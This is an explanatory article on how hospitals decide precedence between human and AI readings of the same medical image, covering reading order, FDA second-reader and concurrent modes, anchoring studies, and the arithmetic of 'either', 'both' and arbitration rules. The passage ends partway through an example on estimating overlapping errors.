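# Routing and reconciling human and AI readings of the same clinical image

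## The readings an image can receive, and what precedence means

A reading, or read, is one reader's answer to what an image shows. Radiologists, doctors who diagnose disease from images such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, write their readings up as reports, which other doctors use to treat the patient. Hospitals and screening programmes now also run AI software on the same images, often to look for the same disease, so a single chest X-ray can receive several readings for pneumonia. A difference between two answers to the same question is called discordance. Precedence determines which reading people see first, which they act on provisionally, which settles a dispute and which stands as current in the record.

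### The human readings

A patient comes to an emergency department with a fever and a cough. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray, the image goes to the hospital's archive, and the emergency doctor opens it within minutes. The doctor may write no more than a line about this reading in the notes, but treatment often depends on it. According to *Radiographer Preliminary Image Evaluation Accuracy in Interpreting Paediatric Trauma Radiographs*, the radiologist's report is often not ready when emergency staff have to treat, so they rely on their own interpretation. These staff can include anyone from an intern to a consultant, as well as nurse practitioners and physiotherapists.

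In a teaching hospital, the next person to open the image is often a resident, a doctor training in radiology. The resident gives a preliminary read, an early interpretation that clinicians may act on before the final report exists. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body of US radiologists, warns in its practice parameter on communicating findings that a preliminary report "very likely will contain limited or incomplete information". It still wants the hospital to archive a copy, labelled as preliminary and with the time of delivery, because a treatment decision may have depended on it. A preliminary read is also called a wet read, a term from the days of wet film. But the ACR uses "wet reading" to mean a quick informal opinion that never becomes a formal report, so a hospital policy that contains the term should define it.

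The attending, the fully qualified radiologist who supervises the resident, makes the final read and signs the report, which ACR treats as the definitive account of the examination. If the final read differs from the preliminary read in a way that matters, ACR wants the treating doctor to be told as soon as possible and the final report to document that message. Corrections after signing go into an addendum, a dated addition to the report. A colleague who reviews the image afterwards, perhaps as a quality check, makes an over-read.

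Screening works differently, because most of the people who come are healthy and no doctor is waiting for the result to treat them. In many European breast screening programmes, two readers assess every mammogram, which is called double reading. Each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second read may be blinded, meaning the second reader does not see the first reader's result. If the two disagree, the case usually goes to arbitration, where a further reader or a panel decides.

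An attending outranks a resident, so the attending's reading stands when they disagree. Two screening readers have equal rank, so the programme has to supply an arbitrator. AI has no natural rank in either arrangement, so somebody has to assign it one.

### The forms of AI output

The form of the software's output matters for precedence because it can range from little more than a hint to a full reading.

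A triage flag is an alert that moves a case up the reading list or notifies a clinician. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, tested one on 97,651 radiographs at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. It was meant to find cases of pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse) that needed prompt action. A flag affects the order of work and is not a diagnosis. ACR's 2026 practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, advises against using triage software to diagnose unless the practice has made an informed decision to do so. But a flag still hints at the AI's reading, so a trainee who opens a case from the top of an AI-sorted list has already lost the chance of a blinded first look, as the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026)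 points out.

Marks on the image go further, because they show the reader where to look. They may be outlines or a heat map, a coloured overlay that is brightest where the software found something. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a product of this kind for chest X-rays in September 2026.

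A score is a number that shows how strongly the image points to a given finding. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) studied a system in a Turkish emergency department that scores each of eight chest findings from 1 to 100 and adds an overlay when a score is above 50. One product can therefore produce several forms of output at once.

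A draft report is a full reading in prose for a radiologist to edit. At Northwestern, radiologists used AI drafts for 11,980 readings in live care. Huang and colleagues found that the drafts were associated with a 15.5% gain in documentation efficiency and no change in clinical accuracy. Other products are not yet on the market. Aidoc's First Read received a breakthrough designation from the FDA in June 2026. This designation can speed up review but is not a clearance. First Read was still investigational on 30 November, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

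Drafts also make it harder to tell one reading from another. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a hospital workflow in which a radiologist pastes the AI's text into the reporting system and edits it. Junior doctors there write the initial reports, and a senior doctor reviews and signs them. The signed report can then combine the readings of the AI, the junior doctor and the senior doctor without showing who contributed what.

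The vocabulary makes this worse. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes First Read's output as "preliminary" report text, and hospitals use the same word for a resident's read. ACR's communication parameter distinguishes a draft, which only a radiologist can open, from a preliminary report. By that test, the AI's text works as a preliminary read if the access settings let the emergency doctor open it before a radiologist has reviewed it, whatever the vendor calls it.

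The standalone decision is at the far end of the range, where the software's answer becomes the report and no person reads the image. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that Oxipit holds the first European approval (a class IIb CE mark) for software that does this with chest X-rays showing no abnormality. A British hospital could not use it that way, because UK rules on medical radiation still require a human to sign the report.

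### Sensitivity, specificity and the operating point

Most of these outputs start as a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, called the operating point, above which the system calls an image positive. At a given operating point, sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls negative.

Suppose 100 patients have a chest X-ray, and 20 of them have pneumonia. The same software, with the same scores, might give these results at two thresholds (the figures are invented):

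| Positive if the score is above | Pneumonia cases called positive | Healthy cases called negative | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 70% | 95% |
| 30 | 18 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 90% | 75% |

At the lower threshold, the software finds four more pneumonias, but false alarms rise from 4 to 20. Changing the threshold can only trade missed cases against false alarms without making the software itself better or worse, so its accuracy can't be stated without the operating point.

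Hospitals make this trade in practice. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, describe a public clinic in Singapore where the team lowered the threshold of a chest X-ray system from 0.15 to 0.10 to miss fewer abnormalities. In validation, the new setting had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. Over ten weeks of use in 2025, the software called 410 of 587 X-rays (70%) abnormal. If both validation figures had held, about 64% of the X-rays would have to have been truly abnormal, which seems high for primary care. That is possible if findings such as old scars count as abnormal. But a higher rate of false alarms than in validation is at least as good an explanation, and some of the clinic's doctors complained that the tool overcalled.

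The trade-off between sensitivity and specificity is harsher for standalone decisions, because no second reader can catch a missed disease. Nash and colleagues cite studies that pushed sensitivity above 99%, which lowered specificity to between 28% and 67%. At 28% specificity, nearly three quarters of normal X-rays would still go to a radiologist.

Some hospitals cannot change the threshold. The manufacturer of the Turkish system had fixed it at 50, and Damar and Yaman could not obtain the scores below that. Human readers also have operating points, since some doctors report pneumonia on weaker evidence than others, but these are not settings that can be looked up.

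### The question IHE left open

Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) is a standards body that writes specifications, called profiles, so that hospital systems from different makers can exchange information. Its October 2021 white paper, *AI Interoperability in Imaging*, mapped what AI in imaging would need from these profiles. In section 3.6.5, on delivering AI results to the people and systems that use them, Genereaux, O'Donnell and colleagues asked future profile writers how a hospital combines human and AI results and routes them through the whole workflow when both perform the same task, such as assessing an image for pneumonia. The complications they listed were preliminary or wet reads, blinded reads, reads that come straight from the imaging machine, and resident reads.

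They did not answer it; the white paper was meant to collect needs and leave the solutions to later profiles. (IHE has since written some, including one for recording how a person assessed an AI result.) They return to it in their pages on feedback, asking how a clinician's verdict on an AI result relates to over-reads and double reads, and whether the same procedures could serve both.

The professional guidance of 2026 leaves much of the question to each hospital. The ACR announced that its Council had approved the practice parameter for imaging AI at that year's annual meeting. Under the text put to the Council, practices should consider whether AI output should go straight into the patient's record or only after a qualified physician has reviewed it, whether the radiologist reports a disagreement with the AI, and whether other clinicians or patients can open the output themselves. The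 text does, however, recommend against passing on or permanently storing AI output that no qualified user has worked into the ordinary report.

### Four questions of precedence

"Combined and routed" covers several decisions that different people in a hospital tend to make at different times. It helps to pull them apart:

1. Who sees which result first?
2. What do clinicians act on in the meantime?
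3. Who settles a disagreement?
4. Which version stands in the record?

The answer to each question may be a different reader. In the usual emergency workflow, the resident reads first and the emergency doctor acts on that reading, but the attending settles any disagreement and the attending's version stands. The resident's reading may therefore have the most effect on the patient that night, even though it has the least authority. A policy that only gives the radiologist the final word doesn't cover the hours before the radiologist reads the image. A written protocol, such as one for pneumonia overnight, has to answer all four questions.

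The Singapore clinic answered at least the first three. Its doctors see the AI output with the X-ray, before any radiologist has reported. They may act at once on an AI reading of "normal", while X-rays the AI reads as "abnormal" go to a radiologist for a same-day report. A doctor can override either default. A radiologist still reports every image. If the report arrives the next day, another doctor checks it, and the clinic can call back a patient who went home because of a wrong "normal".

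At the Turkish hospital, the AI result appears in the viewer that emergency physicians use, a median of four minutes after the X-ray, but not on the radiology department's reporting workstations. By itself, this arrangement determines only who sees the AI result, not which reading takes precedence when the AI and a physician disagree, and such disagreements can be common. Damar and Yaman had an experienced emergency physician reread 920 chest X-rays without seeing the AI output, and checked both readers against CT. Of the 65 patients with a pneumothorax, the AI alone found 31 and the physician alone found 5, so the two disagreed on more than half. The physician had only the image, with no patient history, so disagreement at a real bedside might be less common. In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, a resident and an AI system also often disagreed on emergency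 X-rays, with a kappa of about 0.3 for most findings, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Suppose the AI in such a hospital marks a pneumothorax, and the emergency physician looks at the same image and is not convinced. The display setting does not determine whether the physician should treat, wait or order a CT scan. Two hours later a radiologist signs the X-ray as clear. The radiologist has not overruled the AI, because they had not seen the mark or been told about it. A doctor who opens both systems the following week will find a pneumothorax reported in one and a normal chest in the other, with no rule for deciding which reading is current.

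## Choosing who reads first and who sees whose result

In the pneumothorax example, the emergency physician could see the AI's mark and the radiologist could not. Perhaps nobody chose this, and it followed from where the hospital had connected the software. But knowing another reader's answer changes how people read an image, so a hospital should decide deliberately who sees whose result.

### Five arrangements

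Suppose that an AI system and a radiologist both check a chest X-ray for pneumonia.

If the AI result comes first, the radiologist opens the image already knowing it from a flag on the reading list or a draft report. This can speed up reporting. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a live deployment in which AI moved suspected pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs) up the list, and the mean time to a report on positive scans fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. However, the radiologist may anchor on the AI result, giving it too much weight because they saw it first. Anchoring can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own judgement or the image contradicts it.

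The AI result can also appear alongside the image. The radiologist then needs to read the image only once, and the AI's marks can guide the search. But false marks can mislead, and the radiologist may search less carefully where there are no marks. If the marks are already on when the image opens, this is the same as the AI-first arrangement.

Alternatively, the software can withhold its result until the radiologist has recorded an answer, and then let the radiologist revise it. This gives the hospital an independent human reading and a chance to catch what the radiologist missed. But people are inclined to defend an answer they have just written down, so the radiologist may dismiss a correct AI result. A radiologist who knows that the AI result is coming as a check may also look less carefully the first time.

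The clinician and the AI can each read the image blinded to the other's result. Agreement is then stronger evidence, because neither reading influenced the other. When the readings disagree, somebody has to compare them before the disagreement can help the patient. If nobody is assigned to do that, the hospital has two conflicting answers and no decision.

Finally, the hospital can split either the cases or the steps between the AI and the radiologist. This can save the most labour. With only one reading, there is no conflict to reconcile, but there is also no second reader to notice if it is wrong.

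### The reading modes that the FDA distinguishes

In the United States, the FDA clears an imaging AI product for a stated intended use, which for some products specifies when the reader sees the output. Most imaging AI reaches the market through a 510(k), a notification in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes two modes for software that marks suspicious places on an image. A second-reader product shows its marks only after the clinician has finished an ordinary reading. A concurrent product makes them available at any time during the reading.

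Makers test second-reader and concurrent products differently. For a second-reader product, clinicians in the study read each image unaided and then read it again with the software's marks, often in the same session. For a concurrent product, they read the images with and without the software in separate sessions. FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that the readers don't remember the cases. In the same nonbinding guidance, it asks makers to test a product the way they intend people to use it, and lists timing among the factors that may affect how well clinicians perform with the software.

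Products of both kinds are on the market. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* cites QuantX, a tool for scoring lesions on breast MRI that the FDA authorised as a second reader in 2017. Innolitics's copy of the clearance for Overjet's PARL Assist, a dental product, describes the software as "concurrent read".

Triage software falls outside that guidance and has its own rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*. The software may not mark a location on the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and the usual standard of care remains the default. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, for example, flags chest X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax or pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Its clearance summary, which Innolitics also hosts, rules out using the results on their own for clinical decisions.

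In FDA usage, a "second reader" is software that a clinician consults after reading the image, whereas in European breast screening it is another person. A second-reader product in the FDA sense therefore does not replace a screening programme's second radiologist.

A hospital can use a product outside its cleared use without changing the software. For example, it might buy a second-reader product and set the marks to appear as soon as the image opens. The maker tested the product on radiologists who had already searched the whole image, so its results don't measure how many diseases radiologists miss when they start from the marks. An emergency doctor who puts in a chest drain because of a triage flag alone is also using the software in a way it wasn't cleared or tested for. A practice that uses a product outside its cleared use needs its own evidence that doing so is safe.

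The FDA denied a petition from Harrison.ai, an imaging AI company, to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* dates the petition to October 2025 and the denial to 1 April 2026.

In *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Carey reports two FDA arguments that matter for reading order. One is that detection software and diagnosis software are not interchangeable. Testing whether marks help a reader find lesions is different from testing a score for a lesion the reader has already picked out.

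The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a product's safety or effectiveness changed. The FDA answered that doctors may not know the truth about an individual patient until the software has already contributed to a misdiagnosis. With a screening mammogram, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a true mark from a false one. So a hospital shouldn't assume that having a radiologist read after the AI will catch its errors.

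Clearances in 2026 have stayed within the existing categories. An FDA record shows that the agency cleared Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise in March as triage and notification software. DeepHealth's chest X-ray product is detection software, according to Imaging Technology News. In November, Hall (2026) reported in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* on a product that covers nine findings at once but is still for triage only.

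Software that drafts whole reports is harder to fit into a reading order. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company release from late November, announces the designation for one such product. Aidoc's First Read has a similar designation. Neither designation establishes when a radiologist should see the draft.

### Before or after a provisional answer

An early experiment on reading order, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), used X-rays of dogs. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, completed the study. Each checked 40 X-rays for 33 findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight entered provisional answers first, then saw the output and could revise them. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and marked those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle.

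Radiologists who saw the AI output from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered before seeing it. The overall gap looks small because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group called it present 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

The clearest sign of anchoring comes from findings close to the threshold. A confidence of 59% is hardly weaker evidence than 60%, but only the finding at 60% gets a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the output from the start, the share of findings called present rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who answered before seeing it, the share rose from 25% to 40%. They rarely changed their answers, so most of that rise probably reflects real differences between the findings. The additional rise among radiologists who saw the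 output from the start seems to be an effect of the triangle itself.

This pull worked in both directions. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the reference answers were most reliable:

| | Accuracy when AI output came with the image | Accuracy when radiologists answered first |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI incorrect | 62% | 66% |

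The AI alone was right on 94% of all findings, so seeing its result early helped more often than it hurt. Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI shown from the start and 90% with it shown later, a difference too small to confirm in this study. With a less accurate AI, seeing the result early could easily hurt more often than it helped. An unplanned later analysis found almost no anchoring on findings that need immediate care (67% against 65% for flagged findings).

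More surprisingly, the radiologists made little use of a late AI result. Those who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they missed much of the help it could have given. They also rated it less useful than the other group did. Both groups took an average of about 190 seconds per image.

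The group that answered first had only eight radiologists, and the study used unusually hard images. Every answer was also set to "no" until the radiologist changed it, so some of the provisional answers may never have been real judgements. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors reading human chest X-rays would revise as rarely.

Experiments that collect probabilities find more change in people's judgments. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people's stated beliefs moved towards the AI's advice, as they had in an earlier experiment with radiologists. These results don't necessarily conflict with those from the dog X-rays. A radiologist who raises the chance of pneumonia from 10% to 35% has been influenced by the AI, but a form that only accepts "present" or "absent" will show no change.

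Wrong AI answers can do much more damage than they did at Mars. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a mammography experiment in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. Experts were as vulnerable as trainees when the AI wrongly suggested downgrading a correct finding. In a randomised experiment also cited in the review, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and explaining the AI's output didn't prevent this. Telling doctors to be careful or giving them a heat map is therefore a weak defence against anchoring.

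Holding back the AI result also makes agreement interpretable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that in routine reading of scans for pulmonary embolism, radiologists agreed with 84.1% of the AI's positive results and 97.2% of its negative results. Those rates alone don't show whether the radiologists checked every scan and found that the AI was usually right, or mostly went along with it.

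*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) uses an interface that records a reader's first answer before showing the AI's, and a hospital could copy it for an audit. Readers tick the features they see, give a diagnosis and rate their confidence. The interface then shows the AI's prediction, its confidence and a heat map, and the reader confirms or changes the diagnosis. The log shows for every image whether the reader agreed with the AI independently, switched to its answer or kept a different one. A hospital could use the interface on a sample of cases to avoid adding a step to every one.

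### AI as the first of two readers

Many workflows can't blind the second reader to the first reading, because the second reader's job is to build on it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested such a workflow with AI as the first reader. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system, Breast-SlimView, each marked suspicious areas as first readers. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases as second readers.

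The marks came from the AI for about half of each second reader's cases, chosen at random, and from one of the five radiologists for the rest. In a separate random split, the researchers disclosed the source of the marks for half the cases and concealed it for the others. All marks were plain boxes, so their appearance did not reveal their source. The second reader could accept, dismiss or add marks, and made the final decision without arbitration. There were 1,760 double readings, counting each breast separately.

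| First reader | Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | First reading alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| AI | Final decision | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | First reading alone | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist | Final decision | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

(These figures are from the paper's results section. Its abstract presents the final figures for the AI-first cases as the AI's own performance, which makes the AI look considerably better than it was.)

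Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the difference to the AI's lower specificity. They had set its operating point to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms than those readers did. The second readers removed some of the false alarms, but not enough to close the gap in accuracy.

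The table also shows a loss of sensitivity, which false alarms don't directly explain. A second reader added more than six points of sensitivity to a radiologist's first reading, but less than two to the AI's. This is probably because second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a human first reader had. Each arm had roughly 184 readings of a breast with cancer, so those 13 dismissals account for about seven points of sensitivity, more than the whole gap in final sensitivity.

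But the second readers also corrected the AI's mistakes more effectively than those of human first readers. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI, after adjusting for whether that reading was right (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Most of this advantage came from removing false positives.

Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were appropriately sceptical of the AI. A simpler explanation is that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false marks on benign macrocalcifications, which are coarse calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. A radiologist would probably not have marked many of those deposits, so the human errors may have been harder to spot. The statistical model accounts for whether the first reading was wrong, but not for how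 obvious the error was.

Telling second readers who had read first also helped. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and in 13.6% when they didn't. These are shares of all cases (the figures fit 84 and 60 out of 440), so they don't show what share of errors was corrected. They also cover both human and AI first readers, although the abstract attributes the gain to knowing that the first reader was AI. Seven of the 13 dismissed cancers were in the disclosed group and six in the concealed group, which suggests that the AI label did not cause the dismissals. This evidence gives hospitals good reason to label AI marks as such.

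How far the results apply to real screening is less certain. More than a third of these women had cancer, compared with the 0.6% the researchers assume for a screening population, and readers who keep finding cancers may look harder. Reweighting the results to 0.6% gives 208 recalls per 1,000 screens with AI first and 168 with a radiologist first, both far more than a screening programme could accept. The readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the study came from a single centre.

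One of the paper's authors, Tardy, is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI system. The main result went against the product, so the affiliation is no reason to doubt it, but the flattering account of how radiologists and AI work together should be read with some caution. A different threshold might also change the comparison. Still, the study undermines the assumption that a human who reads second will simply remove the AI's errors and keep its correct findings.

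### The case for separate roles

If radiologists follow wrong AI answers and dismiss right ones, perhaps they shouldn't be reading the same image together at all. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argued for this in an editorial in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, sets out their three models:

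- In the AI-first model, AI does the opening part of the work, such as gathering the patient's history from the health record, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- In the doctor-first model, the radiologist starts the diagnosis and AI does complementary work, such as writing the report and recommending follow-up.
- In the case allocation model, AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the rest go to both.

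Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that the leaders prefer case allocation. Of the three models, only case allocation directly answers who reads first. Software that summarises a health record or turns a radiologist's findings into a report doesn't give a competing answer about pneumonia. The label "AI-first" can mislead. The RSNA release gives the example of a trauma centre that uses the AI-first model to review chest X-rays overnight. If a radiologist then reads the same X-rays with the AI result on screen, the roles are not separate, and all the anchoring problems return.

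The evidence is mixed on their starting claim, that AI assistance has disappointed. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a study of 61 readers and 360 prostate MRI scans in which AI assistance raised sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Assistance can therefore work, at least in a reader study, but that study compared it with unaided reading. A hospital choosing between assistance and separation would also need to know how the AI did alone. At Mars, the AI alone did slightly better than the radiologists who had its help.

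The claim that radiologists misplace their trust has better support. In Radiology Today, Rajpurkar describes automation bias and its opposite, "automation neglect", which is discounting a valid AI finding. The mammography trainees who made errors by following the AI showed automation bias, and the 13 dismissed cancers look like automation neglect. The dog X-ray study found some of both, depending on when the radiologists saw the AI's output.

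None of those experiments tested the remedy of dividing the work between people and AI. They all had people and AI assess the same images for the same things, and varied the timing, source or quality of the AI's answer. They show that shared reading has drawbacks, but trials of case allocation are needed to show whether dividing the work has smaller ones.

Separation also loses the benefit of a second reading. In the Strasbourg study, a second radiologist raised the sensitivity of a human first reading from 84.3% to 90.7%. Without that check, the AI has to be accurate enough to read its cases alone. Rajpurkar and Topol accept that much of this is unproven, and they call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. Rajpurkar told RSNA that "we're not there yet" with AI that could match the range of a senior resident.

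Critics object that the work doesn't divide so neatly. Rad AI's *If AI Replaces Radiologists, Who Owns The Outcome?* argues that radiologists read a study as a whole, across many possible findings, and that the work is "compressible but not separable". It cites an estimate that AI might cut the workload by about a third, but maintains that somebody must still be responsible for the entire chain. Rad AI sells software to radiologists, so it has an interest in their keeping the whole job.

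The objection still applies, particularly to splitting a single image by finding. If the AI checks for pneumonia and the radiologist for everything else, neither weighs the two possibilities against each other when a shadow could be pneumonia or a tumour. The objection is weaker when each case goes entirely to one reader, because that reader examines the whole image. But the AI must then cover everything that matters on the image, which a pneumonia detector does not.

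*AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* describes an intermediate arrangement in which radiologists supervise several AI models and assess their outputs. A supervisor who sees an AI's answer before looking at the image can still anchor on it, which is the problem that separation was meant to solve.

Rajpurkar doesn't expect hospitals to settle on one arrangement. He suggests that a trauma centre could switch from AI-first at night to doctor-first when it teaches residents. That makes sense, because seeing the AI's answer early harms trainees most. But the hospital would then have to record which arrangement applied to each case. Otherwise, a doctor who later sees that the AI and a resident agreed on pneumonia can't tell whether they found it independently or one went along with the other.

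## Calculating what a combination rule does

A hospital with two readings of the same X-ray needs a combination rule to turn them into one answer. The rule affects how many pneumonias the hospital finds and how many healthy patients it treats by mistake. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of both. A hospital may also have a rule that nobody has written down, for example if its emergency doctors give antibiotics whenever either the radiologist or the AI reports pneumonia.

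### Three rules on 1,000 chest X-rays

Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have pneumonia. The human reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the AI has 85% for both (again, the figures are invented). The human alone finds 80 of the pneumonia cases and raises 90 false alarms. The AI alone finds 85 and raises 135.

To combine the two, the hospital also has to know how often they are wrong about the same patient. The simplest assumption is that their errors are independent. The AI is then just as likely to find a pneumonia that the human missed as one that the human found, so the share of pneumonias that both find is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. The same multiplication gives the other groups:

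| | Both say pneumonia | Only the human does | Only the AI does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with pneumonia | 68 | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| 900 without | 13.5 | 76.5 | 121.5 | 688.5 |

Under an "either" rule, the hospital calls an X-ray positive if at least one reader does. If sH and sA are the sensitivities of the human and the AI, the combined sensitivity is sH + sA − sH·sA. Subtracting sH·sA avoids double-counting the cases both readers find. The hospital finds 97 pneumonias, with about 212 false alarms. Compared with the human alone, it gets about seven extra false alarms for each extra pneumonia it finds.

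A "both" rule calls an image positive only if both readers do, so its sensitivity is sH·sA. It finds 68 pneumonias with about 14 false alarms. The "either" rule thus works like a lower operating point and the "both" rule like a higher one. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls these the OR and AND rules, also known as "believe the positive" and "believe the negative".

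Under arbitration, a third reader decides only the disputed X-rays. In this example, 227 are disputed, 29 with pneumonia and 198 without. If the arbiter is right on 85% of the disputed X-rays with pneumonia and 90% of those without, the hospital finds about 93 pneumonias (68 + 25) with about 33 false alarms (13.5 + 20). The human alone finds fewer pneumonias and raises more false alarms.

But most of this gain comes from the arbiter, and the 85% and 90% figures may be optimistic, because disputed cases have already split two readers and are probably harder than average. An arbiter who tossed a coin would find 82.5 pneumonias with 112.5 false alarms, which is the average of the human and the AI. An arbiter who always sided with the human would reproduce the human's results, and would be right on 41% of the disputed pneumonias and 61% of the disputed healthy cases. An arbiter has to beat those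 two percentages to improve on the human alone.

A combination rule can also take up more of the arbiter's time. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing one of two human readers with AI raised the number of arbitration reads by 60%.

### When both readers miss the same cases

It is usually too optimistic to assume that human and AI errors are independent. A faint pneumonia hidden behind the heart is hard for anyone to see, and the AI works from the same image. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 software experiment as a warning. In that experiment, 27 versions of a program written independently by different people failed together much more often than independence would predict.

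The covariance, c, measures this overlap. Among patients with pneumonia, it is the share that both readers find minus the share that both would find if their errors were independent. The formulas become:

- "Either" sensitivity = sH + sA − sH·sA − c
- "Both" sensitivity = sH·sA + c

The same formulas apply to laboratory tests. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses them to combine blood and faecal tests for a sheep disease.

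With c = 0.05, "either" sensitivity in the example falls from 97% to 92%. That may look small, but the number of pneumonias that both readers miss rises from 3 to 8. Healthy cases have a covariance of their own, because an old scar can fool both readers. If it is also 0.05, the results change as follows:

| Rule | Pneumonias found, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Pneumonias found, overlapping errors | False alarms, overlapping errors |
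|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| AI alone | 85 | 135 | 85 | 135 |
| "Either" | 97 | 212 | 92 | 167 |
| "Both" | 68 | 14 | 73 | 59 |
| Arbitration | 93 | 33 | 89 | 69 |

When the two readers' errors overlap, the "either" rule catches fewer of the missed pneumonias and the "both" rule removes fewer of the false alarms. Arbitration does less of both, because the arbiter never sees a case on which the two readers agree and are both wrong. Overlap also reduces the number of disagreements from 227 to 127, which a manager who watched only the arbitration queue could mistake for an improvement.

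For the same reason, pairing the human with a more accurate AI can give a worse result. Suppose the hospital uses the "either" rule and can choose between two products. One has a sensitivity of 90%, but the human also misses every pneumonia that it misses, so together they find 90%. The other has a sensitivity of only 75%, but its errors are independent of the human's, and together they find 95%. The sensitivity of "either" depends only on the share of pneumonias that both readers miss, which a product's own accuracy figures don't show.

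Fanshawe and colleagues give an example with a stool test for bowel cancer. A single test had a sensitivity of 90%, so two tests under the "either" rule would find 99% of cancers if their errors were independent. In the data, the two tests together found 90%, because the second missed the same cancer as the first. There were only ten cancers, and repeating one test is an extreme case of overlap, so the errors of a human and an AI should overlap less.

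The number of shared misses beyond what independent errors would produce probably varies with the task. Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, compared a commercial AI product with radiologists' reports on X-rays of 197 hip fractures in which the bone had not shifted. The AI missed 2 fractures and the radiologists missed 15, including both that the AI missed. If the errors were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be about 0.15. The radiologists recognised all six fractures that the AI had marked as doubtful. Salzmann and colleagues call the two readers complementary, which fits the doubtful cases better than the outright misses. But two shared misses are too few to estimate the overlap with any confidence.

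### Estimating the overlap from local readings

To measure c, a hospital needs a set of X-rays that a human and the AI have read blinded to each other, and a trustworthy answer for each one from CT or an expert panel. Suppose 200 of these patients turn out to have pneumonia:

| Both found it | Only the human | Only the AI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 14 | 24 | 16 |

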